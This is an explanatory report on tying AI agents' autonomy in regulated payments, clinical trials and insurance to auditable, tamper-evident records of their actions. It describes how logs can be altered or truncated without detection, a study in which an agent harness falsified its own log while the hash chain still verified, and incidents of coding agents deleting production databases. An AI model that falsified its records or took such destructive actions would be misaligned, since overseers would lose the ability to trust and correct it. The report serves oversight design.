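# Conditioning AI agent autonomy in regulated domains on auditable records of their actions

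## What does it mean to make an agent's autonomy depend on its records?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses software tools to take actions such as sending a payment or filing a form. Companies in finance, health care and insurance are starting to give agents work that employees used to do and sign for. Under one proposal, an agent may act without human approval only if it leaves a trustworthy record of what it did, and how much it may do depends on what that record shows.

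In October 2026, the payments software company BILL, the card network Visa and the invoicing company Billtrust launched a live pilot in which agents pay invoices from start to finish through suppliers' web portals, according to Bramwell's *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (2026). The buyer still controls which invoices to approve, according to Radar Digital's *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents*. But an agent could still pay the wrong amount, pay twice, or act on a forged email that gives a new bank account. A deeper problem, described in PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), is that a company that gives one agent access to email, procurement and payments can concentrate financial controls developed over decades in a single identity. If a payment goes wrong, the buyer,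 the supplier, the bank and the external auditor will all want to know who approved what.

Suppose next that a hospital's agent reads a patient's chart, compares it with the entry criteria of a clinical trial and enrols the patient. It might miss a drug on the exclusion list, or rely on a consent form that the trial has since replaced. The patient, the trial's sponsor, its ethics committee and the medicines regulator would all want to know about either mistake. Published designs are more cautious than this example. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for clinical coordination, requires human approval before high-risk actions.

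Insurance claims raise similar questions. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) reports that the vendor CLARA Analytics has launched what it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims. An agent authorized to approve claims could pay for an injury the policy excludes, or treat two claimants with the same facts differently. The claimants, the insurer's auditors and the insurance regulator would then ask for its reasons.

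Ordinary software logs often cannot supply the necessary records. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioner's survey of agents in regulated finance, found that most agent frameworks produce logs good enough for debugging. But without extra components, none of them produced a record of each decision that a lender could use to explain a refusal of credit, as the law requires.

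### Autonomy and its levels

Autonomy here means how much an agent may do without a person approving each action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it more broadly, as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Under both definitions, autonomy differs from capability, because a very capable agent still has little autonomy if it must ask before each step.

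The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an agent and is responsible for it, such as a bank, hospital or insurer. A *counterparty* is another party that may accept or refuse the transaction, such as a merchant, card issuer or trial sponsor. An *action record* is a stored entry that gives the details, authority and outcome of one action. For a supplier payment, the entry would give the amount, the payee and the invoice, the person or policy that authorised the payment, and whether the bank accepted it.

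Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user. Their running example is an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI. The last column below applies the same roles to supplier payments.

| Level | User's role | What the user still does | Example in supplier payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help | A clerk prepares each payment and the agent fills in details on request |
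| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time | The clerk and the agent split the day's invoices between them |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | The agent plans the payment run and asks which suppliers matter most |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent pays routine invoices and asks before paying large ones |
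| 5 | Observer | Watches the activity logs and can switch the agent off | The agent pays every invoice and the finance team reads the log |

Records matter more at the higher levels in the table. At level 4, Feng and colleagues worry that users will approve requests without reading them, and that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential. At level 5, the user has only the logs and an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents that a company builds for itself, has since adopted all five levels and calls for more rigorous controls at the higher ones.

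Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*, digital documents that set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. An outside body, perhaps a government agency or a non-profit, would issue them. The developer would give that body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent will behave at a stated level and no higher. The body would run private tests and issue the certificate if the agent behaved as described. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to apply again.

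To work out an agent's autonomy level, Feng and colleagues suggest letting it try a set of tasks alone and then adding user help round by round until it reaches a chosen success rate. This fits poorly with the rest of their proposal, because the test measures how much help an agent needs, while the certificate is supposed to cap how much freedom it has. They themselves insist that one can change without the other.

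A bigger gap for regulated work is that the evidence comes from tests before launch. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) makes such tests stricter, with more scenarios and a higher pass mark at each level of autonomy. But they still cannot show a supplier's bank whether the agent kept within its limits last Tuesday, which takes evidence from the agent's operation.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

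*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ideas that people often confuse. *Accountability* is the goal that someone examining a system afterwards can establish whether it followed the rules and, if it didn't, who must answer for that. A system has *auditability* if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. *Auditing* is using that evidence to reconstruct and judge what happened.

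In their example, a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service and emails the result on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company can appoint an auditor that afternoon. But if nobody had arranged to record the query's content, or that a policy check had blocked an earlier draft, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or tried to get around them.

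Nian and colleagues conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Given their definitions, this is close to a tautology. The useful point is that an auditor cannot later add details the system never captured or retroactively strengthen a log's protection, so the deployer has to decide what to record before the agent acts. The paper divides auditability into five dimensions, from recoverable actions to protected evidence, and tests some of the mechanisms for them separately, but it does not fully audit a deployed system.

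### Three ways to tie permission to records

The most basic rule is that a deployment may not launch unless it can record what its agent does. The deployer must install logging at every tool through which the agent acts, and someone must check it. Nian and colleagues describe a scan of the agent's code that could flag an email tool without structured logging, or a database query with no place for an approval. The EU AI Act similarly requires that high-risk AI systems be able to log events automatically throughout their life, as Shaw (2026) notes in *No Decision Without a Record*. A launch check is repeated whenever the agent or its tools change. It shows that the system can keep records, but it doesn't show that the system kept one for a particular payment.

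A stricter rule requires each action to be recorded before the agent can execute it. Shaw illustrates why with an agent that issues a 450-dollar refund. The control system allows the refund and the agent pays it, but the database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries, including the refund's. After a restart, the log still passes its tamper check because the surviving entries are intact. An auditor trying to find out who authorised the refund would find no record of it and no sign that an entry is missing.

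Oathpost, the control system that Shaw tested, durably stores each decision before returning it to the agent's software, and returns no decision that it cannot store. *Bounded Agents* (2026) likewise requires stored evidence before an action can execute. Both need a gate, a control that blocks an action until its record exists, so a fault in the record store can also halt the agent's work. When Shaw deliberately caused faults, Oathpost recorded some decisions that reached the agent's software too late or not at all, so an auditor cannot assume that a recorded action took place.

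The third rule works over weeks or months. It widens the agent's limits as the agent builds up an audited history without problems, and narrows them when problems appear. It requires everything a per-action rule requires, plus someone to audit the history, measures of good conduct, and a way to change permissions quickly. *Soei* (2026) proposes a rule of this kind for coding agents, with levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, an agent only suggests code and needs no evidence. At the highest, it merges and deploys code unattended, which requires, among other things, signed proof of where each piece of output came from and automatic revocation if results get worse. An agent would lose its level if a model upgrade raised one of the tracked error measures.

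*ClinGuard* grants autonomy separately for each combination of task type, care pathway version and hospital unit, so a clean record in one unit does not carry over to another. If safety measures cross their thresholds, a "circuit breaker" reduces the agent's autonomy. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a working system for running scientific computing jobs, keeps its agent at a low level of autonomy. The agent can read files and edit the user's own workflow without asking, but a person must approve every job submission. Its developers say they would relax this requirement for a class of actions only on evidence that the agent can perform them reliably without human correction.

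A spending limit alone does not make an agent's autonomy depend on its records. In a scenario from *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a procurement agent places routine reorders by itself but sends a multi-year exclusive contract to the procurement director. That boundary would be the same whether the agent's past record was spotless or poor. The application considers the agent's history when it reviews the audit trail over a quarter and finds, for example, that the agent has begun to accept unusually thin margins from new suppliers. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) would also have a severe anomaly immediately pause or revoke the agent's authority.

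*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the most general version of this idea. A person or organisation sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. Below that ceiling, the system keeps recalculating what the agent may do from evidence that is both valid and applicable to present conditions. For example, a trading agent may have been given more authority based on evidence from calm markets. A severe disruption can make that evidence inapplicable even if the agent has not changed, and its authority might then shrink to smaller positions or to recommendations only.

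Shajari's design also covers actions already in progress by giving each change of authority a new version number. If the agent queues an order under version 41 and a cut to its trading limit then creates version 42, the control point rejects the old order and requires a fresh authorisation. Shajari tested the design in trading scenarios with a simulated broker, which provides little evidence yet of how it would work for hospitals or insurers.

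Any weakness in how individual actions are recorded also weakens rules based on an agent's history. If entries disappear when systems fail, and agents also make mistakes then, the remaining records will make the agents' conduct look better than it was.

### The case for the scheme, and the main doubt

The idea grew out of earlier work on making agents' actions visible. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) examined agent identifiers, which show that an agent is involved in an interaction and sometimes which one; real-time monitoring, which flags problems as they occur; and activity logs. They wanted logs mainly so that investigators could trace the causes of an incident afterwards. They connected identifiers to permission, suggesting that a service provider might reject an agent's request if it came without certain guarantees, for instance about the agent's security.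 They also warned that information about a person's agents may amount to information about the person, and they did not call for immediate adoption of these measures.

The best argument for going further is that records can replace part of the discipline that employees are under, if they determine what an agent may do next. As Shajari observes, professional judgement, supervision, separation of duties and the prospect of losing the job restrain a clerk who could misuse a payment system. An agent has no job to lose, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically and in detail, which nobody can do with a human agent. Relying on these records also gives deployers an alternative to approving every action by hand, where reviewers tend to start approving actions without reading them, as Feng and colleagues fear.

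Insurers have their own reason to want records of agents' work. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes using them to price the losses that agents cause, and calling in a human reviewer only when the expected loss justifies the cost.

The main objection comes from incidents listed in the same paper, in which coding agents deleted production databases and wiped home directories with single tool calls. A perfect record of such a call helps people explain the loss and perhaps decide who should pay for it, but it does not restore the data. Nian and colleagues consider the related view that blocking bad actions matters more than auditing them later. They reply that both are needed, since blocked actions still have to be explained and allowed ones traced, and that one checkpoint can block actions and write the record.

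That is a fair reply to anyone who would do without audits, but it does not show that records prevent harm. A gate that checks only whether a record exists will let through a well-documented payment to a fraudster. To stop it, the gate must also check the payment against a rule that the payment breaks. Narrowing an agent's limits in response to bad conduct also comes too late to prevent the first bad action. How much this matters depends on what the deployer can undo. A buyer can sometimes recover a mistaken payment or deduct it from the next invoice, but a hospital cannot take back a trial drug that a wrongly enrolled patient has already received.

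## What must a record contain before an action can be judged from it?

An auditor can judge whether a payment broke a rule only if the records contain the facts on which the rule depends. A spending limit depends on the amount, for example, and an approval rule depends on who approved the payment and when. Nian and colleagues describe what a sound audit has to establish as a verdict with five parts:

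V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, and ν (nu) is the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated rule. The responsible component, or chain of people and components, is r, and σ (sigma) is whatever protects the supporting record from later changes.

### The five dimensions and how to measure them

Each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the record. Nian and colleagues call these properties the dimensions of auditability.

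| Part | Dimension | Auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: relevant actions with any entry ÷ all relevant actions. Record fidelity: needed fields that survive ÷ all needed fields, averaged over the recorded actions |
| c | Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: phases the auditor can identify ÷ phases that occurred |
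| ν | Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Structural policy decidability rate: rules the record can settle ÷ all rules |
| r | Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: relevant actions with a full chain ÷ all relevant actions |
| σ | Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | A four-step scale, from no protection to signed entries |

Suppose a company's agent sends 100 supplier payments in a week and its log has entries for 98 of them, so the log's action coverage rate is 98/100. To reconstruct a payment, an auditor needs the amount, the payee, the invoice number and the bank's response. If the log always omits the payee, its record fidelity is 3/4. A log that records every tool call but none of the details has perfect coverage and a fidelity close to zero.

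The deployer decides which actions count as relevant. These actions would normally include tool calls, database queries, approvals and handovers between agents, but not every internal state of the language model.

Suppose a payment went through five phases. The agent drafted it, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed it, a manager approved it and the bank executed it. A log with only the first and last phases covers 40% of them and makes a payment that needed a second attempt look routine. A companion measure, the gap burden, adds up the steps or the time in the missing phases. It can distinguish between two systems that each cover 90% of phases when one misses a single step and the other misses a thousand. Neither measure shows whether a missing phase never happened or was not recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems may need explicit markers at the start and end of each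 phase, and they treat this as an open problem.

Under their definition, an agent's run is auditable if its record reaches a chosen threshold on each of the main measures. They give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and the averages can mislead. A log that omits one payment in a thousand has 99.9% coverage whether the missing payment was for $20 or $2 million. Calculating coverage also requires knowing how many payments were made, which the agent's own log cannot establish.

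Nian and colleagues argue that any of the five dimensions can fail while the other four are met. They considered adding others, such as timeliness and privacy, but concluded that policy checkability already covers timeliness and that privacy is a limit on how deployers collect evidence. They have no formal proof that five are enough. None of the earlier approaches they reviewed covered all five, and most neglected integrity and lifecycle coverage.

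### How one missing field can block a verdict

Policy checkability covers only structural rules, which a program can check from recorded fields, such as a rule that payments need prior approval. It doesn't cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because someone has to interpret what the agent disclosed.

An auditor who checks a structural rule against a record can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the question is undecidable from that record. A rule is undecidable if it requires a field that is missing from every entry that could help decide it, however many events the system has logged (Nian and colleagues, Proposition 1).

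Let F be the set of fields the rule requires, and let F₁, F₂, …, Fₙ be the sets of fields in the n relevant entries. By definition, the auditor can decide the rule only if F ⊆ F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ, meaning that the entries together supply every required field. If a required field appears in none of the entries, the auditor cannot decide the rule. Adding more entries in the same format does not help, because they lack the same field.

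Suppose an insurer requires a named person to approve any payout over $5,000 before it is made. Its agent logs the amount, the time of any approval and the time of payment, but the log has no field for the approver. Assume that the log contains every approval.

| Payout | Amount | Approved | Paid | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3,200 | No approval | 10:02 | Complies, because it is under the limit |
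| B | $12,000 | 09:41 | 10:05 | Undecidable, because nothing shows who approved it |
| C | $7,500 | 11:30 | 10:40 | Violates, because the approval came after the payment |

Payout B is the kind of case the proposition describes, because the log would look the same whether a claims manager, another agent or an automatic default had approved it.

An auditor can decide A and C even though their records also lack the approver, because no name in that field would change the finding. Read literally, the proposition would make both undecidable, so the formal definition is stricter than it needs to be. A missing field matters only where the finding depends on it, which in this example means every payout over the limit with an approval at the right time. These are the payouts for which the insurer most needs to show that it followed its rule.

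The proposition also does not rule out a log that names the approver for only one payout, because the field still appears somewhere in the union. Auditors should therefore apply the test to each payout separately. The decidability rate can also hide gaps. If auditors can settle 19 of the insurer's 20 rules from the log, the rate is 95%, even if the remaining rule controls large payouts.

An approver field is not enough if the agent fills it in by itself. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a hypothetical case in which a firm's policy requires a person to approve any external email with an attachment. The approval must be a grant, a permission issued by an authorisation server that others can check. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's account, but the server had no matching grant. Zhao finds a violation, provided the server's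 log is complete. The interface's log shows only that the interface attributed a confirmation to that account.

For another email in the same case, the agent's log contained no reference to a grant, and the firm had lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage, so the result is undecidable. Someone may have approved the email, and reporting a violation would treat the missing record as proof that no one did. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

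The insurer's record should therefore point to a grant that names the approver, the payee and the amount. It should also identify the version of the rule in force, because a $7,500 payout breaks a $5,000 limit but would be allowed if the insurer had raised the limit to $10,000 the week before. If the agent's autonomy depends on its record, a payout that can't be judged cannot count as compliant, or a deployer could improve the agent's history by logging less.

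### Tracing an action back to a person

An auditor who has found a violation still has to establish who was responsible. Suppose a claims manager asks an agent to settle a water-damage claim. The agent passes the payment to a sub-agent, which calls a payment tool, which sends an instruction to the bank's payment service. To trace the payment back to the manager, the auditor needs evidence of four handovers:

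1. From the user to the agent: who gave the instruction, and within what limits.
2. From the agent to the sub-agent: which agent received the task, what it was told to do and what authority came with it.
3. From the sub-agent to the tool: which tool and version it called, with what payee and amount.
4. From the tool to the service: which credential the tool presented, and how the bank responded.

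Nian and colleagues count this chain backwards from the component that carried out the action and stop at the first gap. If the log identifies the bank's service, the tool and the sub-agent but is missing the handover from the main agent, the chain has a recovered depth of three out of five. The payment then adds nothing to attribution completeness, even if the manager's name appears elsewhere in the log, because nothing connects the manager to this payment.

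Sometimes there is no single chain. Two agents might each supply part of the assessment that led to a payout, so the auditor has to recover a network of influences. Software that checks actions as they happen doesn't solve this by itself. The control system that Nian and colleagues tested recorded the immediate executor and the session, but not the full chain of delegation above that executor.

Identity credentials make some of these links easier to verify. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to provide them with existing internet standards. Each agent gets one stable identifier and a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. When the agent contacts a tool, it proves that it holds the key. The paper advises against permanent API keys, the fixed passwords that much software uses, because they don't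 identify who is using them. It also prohibits giving the language model itself access to any credentials, since an attacker might trick the model into revealing them.

Delegation works through OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account. The user logs in to an authorisation server and approves the agent's request, and the server issues an access token. The token has separate fields identifying the agent and the user, and the payment tool can read both. Inside the tool, a narrower *transaction token* can replace the access token. It is tied to one transaction and its details, so an attacker who stole it could not use it for a larger payment.

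A valid token shows that software with the agent's key made the request under the user's authority. It shows that the user wanted this particular payment only if the approval covered the payee and amount. Kasselman and colleagues address part of this problem by requiring software to connect any confirmation in the agent's interface to a grant from the authorisation server. They acknowledge that asking the user for approval mid-task may need more technical work, because their recommended protocol does not suit this well.

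Chains are most likely to break between organisations. An agent's identifier is unique within a trust domain, such as one company's systems, and another company may use a different authorisation server. In Kasselman and colleagues' design, the agent exchanges its token for a grant that the second server will accept, then uses the grant to obtain a new token. This carries authority across the boundary, but it does not give the second company the first company's log. In payments, signed mandates can show the merchant and the payment parties what the user authorised.

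The insurer, the agent's vendor and the bank may each hold part of the evidence, and people also paste agents' output into emails and reports with no record of where it came from. Nian and colleagues list two unsolved problems: how to capture a full chain when different agent frameworks log events in different formats, and how several parties could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the whole record.

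One fallback for missing logs is to hide a statistical signal in each agent's text. In tests with four to six agents, this method matched 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test, with every agent identifier removed, its attribution rate was only 22% to 24%, compared with about 4% at best for alternative methods. Even a perfect result would show only which agent wrote a passage, not who authorised a payout.

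### What two draft standards would put on record

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has published two drafts that specify what an agent's record should contain. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a complete log format with twelve mandatory fields. Kasselman and colleagues describe an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which covers identity and permission more broadly and requires audit logs to contain at least seven kinds of information.

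| What the auditor looks for | Sharif's Agent Audit Trail | AIMS, from Kasselman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted | Required, with its software version | Required, as an authenticated identifier |
| For which user | No required field | Required if the agent acts for someone |
| Which tool it used | Required for tool calls | Required |
| Payee, amount and other arguments | Required for tool calls, but only as a hash | Not in the minimum |
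| Decision or result | Outcome required | Authorisation decision required |
| Who intervened or approved | Optional, preferably a pseudonym or role | Not in the minimum |
| Which rule applied | Optional, in entries for decisions | Not in the minimum |
| Handover to another agent | Receiving agent and a hash of the task required | No separate item, though a correlation identifier links entries |
| Risk state and withdrawn permissions | Risk score optional | Required where they apply |

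The hashes in Sharif's format protect privacy. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the data, so someone who already has the payment details can check that they match, but nobody can read the payee from the fingerprint. The draft includes a sample log of a £500 transfer, which records a clear sanctions check, the payment policy applied and the agent's approval. The amount appears in a field for estimated cost, but the payee is not readable and the log includes no approval by a person.

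An insurer could follow this format exactly and still be unable to judge payout B from the log alone. The approver might be listed only as "claims supervisor", without a name. Sharif allows deployers to keep the raw data in a separate system linked to the log, and an auditor would need access to that system too. Separate storage is a reasonable way to limit who sees personal data, but the verdict then depends on the raw data being kept for as long as the log.

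Zhao criticises AIMS for a related omission. Its seven minimum items include the action requested but not the arguments that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. For a payout, a log could meet the minimum by showing that an identified agent, acting for an identified manager, asked the payment tool to send money and received permission, without showing the amount or the recipient. Transaction tokens can carry the amount, but Kasselman and colleagues repeat the standard security advice not to log full tokens, so the amount might never reach the record. Zhao suggests tying each approval to the exact arguments it covers and adding those arguments to the minimum.

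Deployers can already do this, since both drafts allow additional information. In practice, Proposition 1 means starting with the rules, listing the fields each one needs, and then checking the log format against that list. The designers of a general format cannot do this for an insurer, because they do not know the insurer's rules.

Both documents are still changing. Sharif submitted the first version as an individual in March 2026. Under that version, a log written entirely after the event could pass as proof that a check had stopped something. The second version, dated 19 August 2026, requires each entry to be marked as made before, during or after the action. It expires on 19 February 2027.

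AIMS has gone further in the standards process. An IETF working group on software identity adopted it, and in September 2026 a group draft replaced Kasselman and colleagues' individual draft, last revised in July. Zhao's criticism applies to the September text. In June, IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed other individual drafts on signed evidence of authorisation and on carrying context between agents.

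Nobody has to follow any of these drafts. Internet-Drafts last at most six months unless renewed, and the IETF asks readers to treat them as work in progress. Zhao notes that "MUST" in such a draft sets a condition for software that claims to implement it and creates no legal duty. A bank or a regulator could still make one of the formats binding by writing it into a contract or a rule.

### What a scan of six agent projects found

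There is little direct evidence on how well existing agents meet these requirements. Nian and colleagues scanned the source code of six well-known open-source projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct). Their scanner, Agent Audit, reported 617 security findings and classified 269 (44%) as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it, which could let an attacker run commands or extract data.

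Nian and colleagues argue that systems with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. If agents do not authenticate each other, for example, a log cannot reliably show which agent delegated a task. The argument is plausible, but the scan did not measure any of the five dimensions, and Nian and colleagues describe its findings as proxy evidence. An agent could log every detail of a malicious command it ran, and a well-secured agent might keep no useful log.

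The count also needs some caution, because only 134 of the 617 findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier. A later version of the tool produced 680 raw findings on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, but automatic sorting marked 615 of them as likely false alarms. Many of those 615 reflected privileges that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions.

The six projects are also a poor guide to regulated industries. They include a benchmark and a simulation of human behaviour, and none is a commercial system. A bank's payment agent might keep much better or much worse records, and its public code, if it has any, would not show which. To measure the agent's action coverage or attribution completeness, an auditor would need the bank's logs and a separate account of what the agent had done.

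## How can an outsider tell that a record is unaltered and complete?

An auditor usually gets an agent's log from the company whose conduct is in question. The auditor has to establish the log's *integrity* (nobody has altered the entries since the system wrote them) and its *completeness* (every relevant action has an entry). Cryptography can protect integrity well with little computation, but a log that passes every cryptographic test may still omit a relevant payment.

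### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

The usual protection is a hash chain. With a good hash function H, such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice find two different inputs that have the same fingerprint. Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry, and ‖ means joining the two. For the first entry, hᵢ₋₁ is a fixed starting value.

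In a toy version, each entry eᵢ is an amount in dollars, and its "hash" hᵢ is the remainder after dividing 31 × hᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ by 997, with h₀ = 0. An agent pays three suppliers $400, $9,000 and $250. The second payment should have been $900, and someone at the company later edits the entry to hide the mistake.

| Entry | Original amount | Stored hash | Amount after the edit | Hash the auditor recalculates |
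|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | 400 | $400 | 400 |
| 2 | $9,000 | 463 | $900 | 339 |
| 3 | $250 | 645 | $250 | 789 |

The auditor recalculates the chain from the start and finds a mismatch at entry 2. If the editor replaces entry 2's stored hash, 463, with 339, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose stored hash was calculated from 463. But if the editor also replaces entry 3's hash, 645, with 789, the whole chain verifies again.

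Anyone who can overwrite a whole hash-chained log can edit an entry and recompute every later hash, because SHA-256 is public and needs no secret. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' tool calls from a separate machine, chains its decisions with SHA-256 and acknowledges this weakness. Only a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere would reveal that a privileged user had rewritten the log.

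Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If the company deletes the $250 payment, the first two entries still pass verification, because no later entry refers to the missing one. The crash that erased the refund in Shaw's example had the same effect by accident.

The company digitally signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A hacker who can write to the log but lacks the key can no longer rebuild the chain with valid signatures. But the company has the key, so it can still alter entries and sign the rebuilt chain.

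Nian and colleagues put signed records at the top of their integrity scale, above append-only and hash-chained ones, because third parties can verify them without relying on the original system. The scale does not consider who holds the signing key, so a log signed by the deployer's own server scores the same as one signed by an outside party, although only the first requires the auditor to trust the deployer.

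### Leaving a checkpoint with someone else

A *checkpoint* is a signed statement of a log's number of entries and its latest hash. Suppose the company had sent its bank the checkpoint "3 entries, 645" on the evening of the payments. The edited log would have 789 as its latest hash and the shortened log would have only two entries, so the bank could detect either change without having seen the log.

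In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) consider a log written and signed by a party that nobody trusts. That party could roll the log back to an earlier point and add different entries from there, so outsiders must keep old checkpoints and demand proof that each new one extends them. If the writer knows that nobody will check a checkpoint, it can tamper with the entries that the checkpoint covers.

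With a simple chain, the proof requires every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach used a *Merkle tree*, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until a single root hash remains. To show that an entry belongs to the tree, the writer supplies only the neighbouring hash at each level up to the root. For a log of 80 million events, this reduces the proof from about 800 MB to 3 KB.

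An outside party that checks and countersigns checkpoints is called a *witness*. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, proposes rules for witnesses. The company must declare the longest interval it will leave between checkpoints, so that a missing one is a warning. The witness compares each checkpoint with the last one it accepted and refuses any that does not continue the same history. A witness run by the company doesn't count. Entries written since the last witnessed checkpoint have no outside protection, so a company that sends a checkpoint every midnight can still rewrite the day's payments that evening.

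A company could also keep two logs and show one to its bank and the other to its regulator. Each would see a log to which entries were only ever added. To detect this, several witnesses have to see the same checkpoints, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains. It describes a network of 15 small devices held by trusted custodians. These witnesses do not examine the contents of the entries.

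*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that an independent custodian hold the signed, numbered records themselves, so that regulators, insurers and counterparties can verify them without the company's cooperation. They could inspect more than a checkpoint would let them, but the custodian would also hold more information about customers, even though the format replaces much of the raw data with hashes. The proposal was an individual IETF draft, due to expire in October 2026.

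### Agent Flight Recorder and public anchoring

Two companies in a dispute may have no witness that both trust. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, use a public blockchain as the outside party, which is known as *anchoring*. Their recorder intercepts each tool call and stores eight kinds of information:

- the action that the model proposed
- the policy checks and their results
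- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the sources the agent had used
- the versions of its code and tools
- who delegated the task.

It deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may prohibit customers from logging it.

The recorder adds each event to a hash chain. After a set number of events, 100 in the main tests, it closes the batch and calculates a Merkle root, Mₜ. It then links this root to the previous batch:

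Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

The blockchain stores only the 32-byte Rₜ and a pointer to the previous batch. The company keeps the events and can encrypt each one under a separate key. It can then let an auditor read three events from a batch of 100 without exposing the other 97, although an auditor who obtained the key for the whole batch could read all of them.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two entries. The table gives the share of cases they detected as they added each layer.

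| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | Chain, batches and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Creating a second valid history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed only changes to the final entry. The 100% scores without anchoring are weaker evidence than they seem, because the edits left the surrounding hashes in place, as a careless intruder might. Only anchoring detected the tampering in the last row, which is the closest test to a deployer rebuilding its own log.

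Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because closing a batch involves signing a blockchain transaction. This overhead would not matter for a supplier payment. Replaying five real coding runs produced a similar pattern, but those runs contained only 38 events.

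Anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates are based on usage measured on a test network and assumed prices. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of activity unprotected. Batches of ten would reduce that to ten seconds but cost ten times as much.

Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test their system against cheaper forms of outside evidence. They accept that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that companies with an agreed auditor may do better with a timestamping service or a shared transparency log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), another design that uses a blockchain, also treats these as possible substitutes if the deployer states whom the auditor must trust. Banks and insurers already have regulators and external auditors who could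 hold checkpoints, so they need a public blockchain less.

### Why none of this reveals an action that nobody recorded

If the agent in the toy example made a fourth payment through a route the logging software did not cover, the log would still contain three correct entries with correct hashes, and every checkpoint would match. Sequence numbers wouldn't help either, because they reveal only entries that were removed after being numbered.

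Bindschaedler and colleagues say that they do not aim for completeness. Mih uses the word only to mean that nobody has removed entries from the history that the checkpoints cover, and acknowledges in the draft that a company could leave actions out or keep a second log.

A coding agent is run by a *harness*, software that passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log as well. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its log while it was running. The chain verified in all 28 runs, 14 in which the harness left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never written.

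Logs also lose content even when no one tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It left replies out of its logs for this reason, or because it had rejected an argument, in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. The remaining entries were accurate, and nothing in the logs indicated that anything was missing.

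Outsiders cannot reliably detect alterations by reading a log more carefully. Dai and colleagues made one careful alteration to each of 115 logs. The AI reader that best told altered logs from clean ones caught 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered logs. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

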